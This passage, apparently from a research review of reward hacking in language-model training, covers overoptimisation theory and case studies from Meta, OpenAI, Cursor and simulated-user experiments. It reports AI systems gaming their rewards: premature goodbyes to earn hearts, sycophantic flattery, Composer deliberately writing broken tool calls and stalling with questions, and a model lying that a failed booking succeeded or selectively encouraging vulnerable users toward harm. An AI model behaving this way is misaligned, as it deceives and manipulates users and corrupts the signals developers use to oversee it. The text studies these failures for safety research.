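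A proxy is hackable if a harmful change to the policy could raise it, whether or not training would find that change. A policy that moved from B towards A would improve on both measures. Skalse and colleagues suspect that their definition is too strict. It also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to discover and which would do little harm.

### Accurate where the policy started

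In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

Suppose the shop's assistant originally wrote A, B and C equally often and never wrote D. Across those replies, the human-label score averages 0.47 and has a correlation of 0.91 with the total, partly because the total includes it. A policy that always writes D gets the highest total in the table but only 0.35 from human labels, so by this definition it has hacked the reward. The high correlation didn't prevent this because it covered only replies that the assistant was already giving.

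Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in RLHF and in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars drove among human drivers, and the true aim was to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed was a reasonable proxy while the automated cars drove like people, but the correlation broke down once reinforcement learning optimised for speed. The researchers also prove that the true reward is guaranteed to improve if the trained policy stays close enough to the starting one, and that the policy can move further from its starting point when the correlation is stronger.

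Optimising a reward can select bad replies even when the reward is almost perfectly accurate on average. Suppose the policy writes D once in 1,000 replies, and the reward is exact for every other reply but overrates D by 0.5, enough to rank it first. The average error is 0.0005, which would look excellent on a test set. But D is chosen whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 0.4% of the time with best-of-4 and 63% of the time with best-of-1,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a related 2023 proof that a policy trained on a reward fitted in the ordinary way to human comparisons can fail, whereas one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses.

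### When a KL penalty doesn't help

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well this penalty works depends on how often the reward is enormously wrong. The paper defines the reward as true utility plus error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

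Suppose the reward error has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t². A policy could write replies with an error of at least 1,000 once in every 1,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. This raises its average reward by about 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.001 × log(0.001/0.000001), or 0.007. With errors of a million, once in a million attempts, the gain is again about 1 and the divergence is 0.00001. The policy can therefore raise its average reward by any amount with almost no divergence, while its ordinary replies get no better and the people reading them don't benefit. If the probability of an error above t shrank like e^(−t) instead, the same strategy would produce a divergence of about 1 in each case.

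If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the best policy's utility grow without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar division in a simple model of a measure and a goal. Normally distributed error does little harm, but if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

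Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best string they found in 1% of replies would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths. This is only mild evidence that those reward models aren't vulnerable to the catastrophic case, because the researchers measured the tails of the reward rather than of its error.

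The shop's proxies can't produce the catastrophic case, because each is capped at 1 and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents it. But the reassuring result for light tails depends on independence, which they concede seems to fail in practice. Independence fails for D, where the same unnecessary facts raise the score and make the reply worse.

### The rise and fall of the true score

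Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its true score falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

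Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gain in the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method. The α term describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly it wears off. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is lost at about 2.7 times that distance.

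For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, or a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing the best of 60,000 would reduce the gain to 0.66, even though the small reward model's score would probably still be rising.

The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gain diminished more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal failures, in which the policy writes text unlike anything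 in the reward model's training data.

They also used the curve to estimate how much fresh labels would help. If a developer retrains the reward model at k evenly spaced points and the constants stay the same, the final gain rises by βd log k. The α term doesn't change, so they infer that fresh labels would help with extremal failures but not with regressional ones. They didn't test this prediction.

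*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fit about as well. The results therefore support the curve's general shape but don't favour the logarithmic form over the quadratic in d.

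Aouad and colleagues investigated how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe neatly. In their theoretical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain can never exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a response is relevant to a prompt. Once K passes the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation can't help, however the developer fits the reward. To raise K safely, a developer needs exponentially more comparisons.

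They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. On new prompts, the highest gain from best-of-n rose almost exactly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than its square root. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

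None of these studies tested the curves against people, whose labels can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned only to appear to grasp a ball because that fooled the people judging it. Each experiment also used only one kind of preference judgement. In a combined reward, more human labels would improve the learned score but would not fix errors in the knowledge base or the rules, so the benefit of extra labels may be even smaller.

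### Whether more signals help

If one score is unreliable, averaging several might cancel out the errors. For k scores whose errors each have variance v and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average error is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging four scores with independent errors reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single score's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scores reduces the variance only to 0.63 of the original, and adding more scores can't bring it below half. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the scores share.

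*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a learned reward is close to the true reward over the starting model's responses, the gains from optimising it carry over to the true reward. It also calculates how quickly averaging brings an ensemble closer to the true reward. This argument depends on the assumption that the individual errors cancel.

Experiments suggest that combining reward models cancels some of their errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles of reward models and used them for reinforcement learning and for picking the best response. The ensembles did better than single reward models. They worked best when their members started from separately pretrained language models, rather than from one language model fine-tuned with different random seeds. Even these more varied ensembles didn't prevent some kinds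 of reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems and rewarded it with four evaluators' average confidence that its solutions were good. Three evaluators were frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the fourth was the policy being trained. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the average reward kept rising while accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The evaluators were not fully independent, because the policy was judging its own solutions, but the three frozen models did not prevent the decline.

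Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes because they have learned from similar text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tests legal knowledge rather than reward models, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak members could also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so the 87% is clearer evidence of shared errors.

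A large gap between scores could still prompt the shop to look at a reply. D's human-label score is 0.35, for example, while its three proxy scores average 0.95. If the four scales are comparable, the shop could also rank replies by their lowest score instead of the sum. That puts A first with 0.70, followed by B with 0.40, D with 0.35 and C with 0.

Now suppose the labellers were impressed by long lists of facts, and the reward model gives D 0.75. The lowest of D's four scores is then 0.75, so D beats A on this measure too, and the scores no longer disagree much. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement reveals errors specific to one judge but not errors they all share.

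The most useful addition is therefore a signal that measures something the others don't. A check that gives 1 to replies that answer the question and 0 to the rest would raise A's total to 4.15 and leave D at 3.20, whereas a second fact-checker would give D another high score. Chen and colleagues' relevance term similarly discouraged padding, and the content criteria that Goldstein and colleagues added kept responses from shrinking to a few words.

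Even that check wouldn't help if the customer's laptop were faulty and she hadn't said so, because A could still score highest on every measure calculated from her message and the shop's documents.

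## What happened when products were trained on user reactions?

Several companies have trained live products on user behavior. Meta's account of one such experiment gives the weights, the live results and what went wrong. The signal was the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from Meta AI, the company's chatbot.

Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would stay. Users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how heavily people used the chatbot that day. But people who already like a product may be more likely to give hearts and to come back, so the figures don't show that earning more hearts would make users stay.

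### Hearts at Meta

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their training data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. In pairs where only one response had received a heart, the model scored that response higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. Filtering the data barely helped with the refusals, so the researchers used a separate safety reward to address them.

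They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with three reward models, including helpfulness and safety models trained on annotators' judgements. They made three versions of the policy, each trained with a different weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to one version in a live test, with at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
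| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts per million prompts rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive version. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain is 0.7% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send dozens. The evidence for the aggressive version's gain is much stronger.

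Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because reward-model scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score, for example, would turn the 16% into about 4%. The 16% loss is a drop of about 0.25 points. If score differences are treated as log-odds, the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. The study doesn't report a human comparison.

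The farewells came from the training data. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The predictor learned this association, and the policy then produced farewells before users had finished. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Another user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

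The farewells can't explain much of the 28% gain in hearts, however. If responses with a farewell were still twice as likely to get a heart, adding farewells to another 2.1% of responses would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer tone, since responses became more cheerful and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may have preferred that tone. It could also have earned hearts without making responses more helpful, as the farewells did, and it is harder to measure than the use of "bye".

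The other two rewards gave less protection than you would expect from their weights. Because each reward had its own prompts, the helpfulness model didn't score answers to prompts from the hearts set. Only the KL penalty and whatever the policy had learned on other prompts discouraged a premature goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when helpfulness is already high, but they left this for future work.

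### Why a correlation of 0.95 gave no warning

Before training the policy, the researchers checked the predictor against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They averaged the predictor's scores on 10,000 prompts for each version, and these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions during live tests.

The researchers hadn't trained any of those ten versions directly for hearts, so the comparison couldn't show what would happen once a policy started to exploit the link between hearts and goodbyes. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation had the same weakness.

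The predictor remained fairly accurate about hearts even after the policy had trained against it. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The main problem was that hearts were a poor indicator of a good conversation, and the correlation between predicted and real hearts does not measure how good an indicator they are.

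### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

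In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

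Adding a signal can have this effect even if the old reward keeps its weight, because the policy can now also raise its score through the new signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a frank response 0.30 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs reward scores the flattering response 0.20 higher, and the other changes favour it by 0.15. With either addition alone, the frank response still scores higher, by 0.10 or 0.15, so a team that tested the additions one at a time would approve each of them. With both, the flattering response scores 0.05 higher.

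Before release, offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update based on the users' response.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add such tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

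### What outsiders could check

Anyone with an account could see the behaviour. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the model praised people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly violated the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

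The cause is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not give the weights or compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward. Its two accounts also leave some doubt about how new the signal was. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of teaching models to follow the Model Spec, while in the second it calls the reward an addition in this update. These could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to have used the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for years.

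For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed over 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company called the update HH internally. Four employees said that users in the A/B test had preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. The channel may not have counted as part of that testing, but the employees describe a much more specific warning than that the model felt slightly off.

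The reporters also write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. This account supports OpenAI's published explanation, though it also comes from inside the company.

The thumbs reward doesn't seem to have been the whole cause. The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from March, and chief executive Sam Altman said the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain GG's sycophancy. It may have amplified an existing tendency, and OpenAI says something similar about user feedback.

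The same report raises a problem for the promised emphasis on the long term, because daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up and it also favoured HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler agrees that OpenAI should have been testing for sycophancy but says that the missing tests were only part of the problem.

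### Keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning

Another group at Meta chose not to use reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' choices between responses. The researchers also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes.

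The team found several biases in these predictors. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a thumbs predictor favours long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognising the kind of conversation without assessing the quality of the response. It can also detect the user's mood from earlier messages. The team used only the predictors for whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and only to help rank sampled responses for fine-tuning.

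Human labels didn't prevent overoptimisation either. On conversations from users, the reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, it preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long live test, the breadth of engagement, which measures how regularly people use the characters, hardly changed (+0.05%), while the depth, which measures how much active users do, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the reward model. They now keep the win rate below 65% and aim for 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement recovered, but the threshold is a rule of thumb based on one bad release.

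Some of the drift had a cause other than the reward. In one experiment, the researchers removed every emoji from each response before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. But engagement was both the project's goal and its measure of success. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people can use a product more while getting less out of it, and the live tests can't rule out that this happened.

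### Training on live coding work

Cursor goes further than either Meta project by training its coding model, Composer, with rewards taken directly from the behaviour of current users. Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. They give no margins of error, and these measures are probably close to what the training rewarded.

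Composer learned two ways to get around its reward. One involved tool calls, the structured instructions it writes to another program to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to write broken ones on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If the model succeeds with probability p, a real attempt has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so a broken call scores better on average whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

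In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed the rate of edits falling, and the team changed the reward. Reward hacking in simulations was already familiar, but AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) points out that this case happened in production, with real users.

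Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to sustain with real users, because people trying to get something done will notice it. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But both hacks arose where the reward didn't capture what users wanted. A programmer who gets a broken tool call is dissatisfied, but her dissatisfaction can't correct the model if the system discards the example.

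Cursor trained its earlier autocomplete model, Tab, on whether users accepted its suggestions. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, this training led Tab to show 21% fewer suggestions and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users got about as much help with fewer interruptions, which is a benefit, but a smaller one than the 28% might suggest.

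### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Before any of these product accounts appeared, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) used simulated users to test whether training on user reactions could produce something worse than flattery and farewells. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on conversations that another language model, playing the user, had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

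In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the policy learned to encourage them.

The therapy result at first relied on every user rewarding encouragement, which is unrealistic, so the researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable in this way, with background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. This earned the most reward because treating everyone the same way would have lost approval from one of the groups. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has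 no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, whereas a user's messages can reveal what she is susceptible to.

The obvious safeguards had mixed results. Adding general safety data, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The safety examples may have had too little to do with the conversations in which users gave approval, as with Meta's separate prompt sets. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

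No real users took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. In one setting, which they describe as unrealistic, a user who follows harmful advice always has a good experience. The same problems appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but they do not show how often real users reward it.

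Later work has examined related questions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) finds that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests models on participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, with real stakes in decisions about public policy, finance and health. It measures how models influence people, but not whether training on user reactions makes models more manipulative.

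### Comparing the cases

| Case | User signal | Weight | Safeguards | How people noticed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | 0.1 or 0.3, beside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety | Separate rewards, KL penalty | Researchers read responses and counted farewells |
| ChatGPT | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Undisclosed | Primary reward, offline tests, A/B test, expert testers | Some testers had doubts; users complained after release |
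| Meta's characters, version 12 | Predicted reactions, secondary to annotators' choices | No figure given | Offline tests, live test | Engagement fell and the two win rates diverged |
| Composer | Edits and other user responses | Undisclosed | Automatic tests before each release | Monitoring showed fewer edits |
| Simulated users | Thumbs from a language model | Whole reward, or mixed with safety data | Safety data, filtering | A language model judged conversations like those used in training |

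A low weight didn't prevent the problem at Meta AI. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes, but the share of responses containing "bye" still nearly tripled. The other companies haven't published their weights, so there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT's thumbs reward was large or a small one was enough to cause the problem.

Meta AI and Cursor's Composer failed in opposite ways because their reward signals differed. Meta AI asked fewer questions because heart reactions rewarded ending the conversation. Composer asked too many because Cursor's reward didn't penalise code that Composer never wrote. A rule that discouraged clarifying questions would have helped Cursor but made Meta's problem worse.

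## Do combined reward models work on new kinds of input?

Meta AI's early goodbyes and Composer's broken tool calls were uncommon until training rewarded them, so the data used to build the rewards contained few examples of either. New responses like these are one of four kinds of new input a reward can receive.

| What is new | Example at the shop | Difficulty for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A customer asks about returning a drone | Judging familiar kinds of reply to an unfamiliar question |
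| Rules or facts | The returns period drops from 30 days to 14 | Applying a rule or document that was missing from the training data |
| Users or periods | Schools start buying laptops in bulk | Interpreting reactions that may mean something different |
| Responses | The policy starts writing Response D, with nineteen facts and a farewell | Scoring a kind of reply that no labeller has seen |

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training data. If they choose those comparisons at random, the prompts are new but the replies come from the same models as the replies in the training data. Suppose a reward model picks the better reply in 90% of comparisons between ordinary replies, but in only 40% of those that involve a padded one. If 5% of the test comparisons involve padding, its held-out accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%. If a policy trained with this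 reward model pads so often that 80% of comparisons involve padding, the same reward model's accuracy falls to 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 40% = 50%.

Reinforcement learning makes replies more likely when the reward model overrates them, so it can do more damage than a random change in the replies usually would. Meta's heart predictor had closely tracked ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but that did not reveal the problem with the goodbyes.

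The policy also has to generalise, and it can fail independently of the reward model. Customers normally interact only with the policy, so if it has learned to write "30 days", it may keep doing so after the rule changes, even if the reward model would give that answer a low score. When ordinary code supplies the reward, the check is as exact on unfamiliar requests as on familiar ones, and any drop in performance on new rules comes from the policy.

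### Look-alike questions

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested reward models on pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). A reward model should score the matching answer higher when given one question and both answers, and the matching question higher when given one answer and both questions.

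The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on human preferences about question answering, translation, paraphrasing and summarising, then built the test from the same four datasets. The reward models picked the right answer 53.6% of the time and the right question 49.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The human baseline, about 82% on both, came from three of the researchers voting on 100 examples. The reward models seem to have mostly learned what a good answer looks like and made little use of the question.

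Swapping in synonyms during training and averaging each score with those of near-identical training examples raised the figures to 57.3% and 54.1%, with little extra compute. Shen and colleagues also report that policies trained with the more consistent reward models gave more useful responses. The test may capture only a small part of what matters. When Rosset and colleagues added pairs that compared an answer with the answer to a related question, their reward model's agreement with people fell slightly. The LLaMA results come from small 2023 models, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

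### Rules the policy hasn't practised

IFEval, the usual test of how well models follow precise instructions, has only 25 types of constraint, and developers can train on all of them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced 58 new ones, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Attached to 300 unpublished WildChat prompts, they form IFBench, which is unrelated to the IFBench that Peng and colleagues built for RewardAgent. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on the new test, while models with only 2 billion parameters could score above 80% on IFEval.

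The researchers conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they also set out to make the new constraints challenging, so some of the difference must come from difficulty. Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the same constraint and changing only the number in it. For example, policies trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences were tested on limits of 1 to 20. Policies trained on a different range from the test did consistently worse than those trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested numbers worked as well as training on the tested range, and often better.

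For their main runs, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraints for training (IFTrain, on which Goldstein and colleagues' model later learned to answer "China") and added IFEval's 25. Code checked every response. In one run they also used a preference reward model as a gate. With V for the code-checked reward and S for the reward model's score, the final reward was

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

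F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0.

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. If V is 1, a response gets 2 when its quality is above the threshold and 0.5 when it isn't. If V is 0, the response gets 0, however well it answers the question.

| Training of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model | IFEval (practised constraints) | IFBench (new constraints) | AlpacaEval 2 (general quality) |
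|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Code-checked reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Code-checked reward with the gate | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on some constraints clearly helped with others, but it made general answers worse. Given a maths question about a flower shop and a list of required keywords, one overtrained policy just printed the keywords over and over in bold. With the gate, the policy regained about 10 of the 12 points lost on AlpacaEval but lost about 15 of the 19 gained on new constraints. The researchers call the combination a good balance, which is truer for constraints used in training than for new ones. Their runs don't isolate the gate's effect, because they report the gated run after 1,100 steps with eight samples per prompt, while their standard set-up used sixteen.

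The training method mattered less on new constraints than on those the model had practised. With the same prompts and starting model, reinforcement learning beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval, which tests practised constraints (89.7 to 79.7), but by only 1.3 points on IFBench, which tests new ones (30.6 to 29.3). A developer who looked only at IFEval would greatly overestimate the advantage on new constraints.

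### When a better checker gives a worse policy

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and used a language model, QwQ-32B, to check all other constraints, such as style. Each check scores a response 1 if it meets all the constraints of that kind and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. The training set had 22,000 instructions with about six constraints each, and roughly 78% of the constraints needed the language model.

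Before training any policy, the researchers tested the checkers on the pairs they had built for RewardAgent, where one response follows the instructions better than the other. The second column below gives the share of pairs in which each checker picked the right response. The other columns give the scores of policies trained with each kind of reward. Multi-IF tests the third turn of multilingual conversations, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraints.

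| What supplies the reward | Right choice in pairs | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | – | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code and QwQ-32B, each for its own constraints | 58.1% | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 37.4% | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B, ignoring the constraints code can check | – | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code only | 48.6% | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
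| Code and a weaker language model | – | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

The combination did best overall, although leaving out the code checks gave a slightly higher score on CFBench. Training on code checks alone lowered the policy's CFBench score below its starting point.

Code beat QwQ-32B by 11 points at picking the right response, yet it produced the worse policy on all three tests. The mix of constraints probably explains this. Code was right on 61% of the pairs that differed only in constraints it can check, and on 13% of those that differed only in style or content. Its overall score suggests that the benchmark had more pairs of the first kind, while the training data had far more style and content constraints. The ranking of two checkers on a reward-model benchmark can therefore reverse in training if the benchmark and the training prompts contain different proportions of each kind of constraint.

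Peng and colleagues also report gains on most of IFEval's constraint types that were missing from their training data. The exceptions were rules about how a response begins and ends, and rules about which language to use, where the starting model was already perfect. On AlpacaEval, the policy trained with both checks rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while the policy that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on code alone fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The different starting points may explain most of this contrast, since the first policy started from a much weaker model and the two finished at almost the same score. The comparison is therefore only limited evidence for adding a language model's judgement.

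### Longer chains of facts

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) tested a knowledge-graph reward on questions that combine more facts than the training questions did. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a drug, a disease it treats and a symptom of that disease. Each link is one hop. The researchers used a language model to turn paths through a medical graph into multiple-choice questions, with one to three hops for training and two to five for testing.

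They first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,660 worked answers, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more questions. A correct answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 1. To this they added

path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × [at least two matches], 1.5),

where coverage is the share of the words for the path's entities that appear in the model's reasoning, and the bracket is 1 if at least two match and 0 otherwise. A penalty for repetition could reduce the result.

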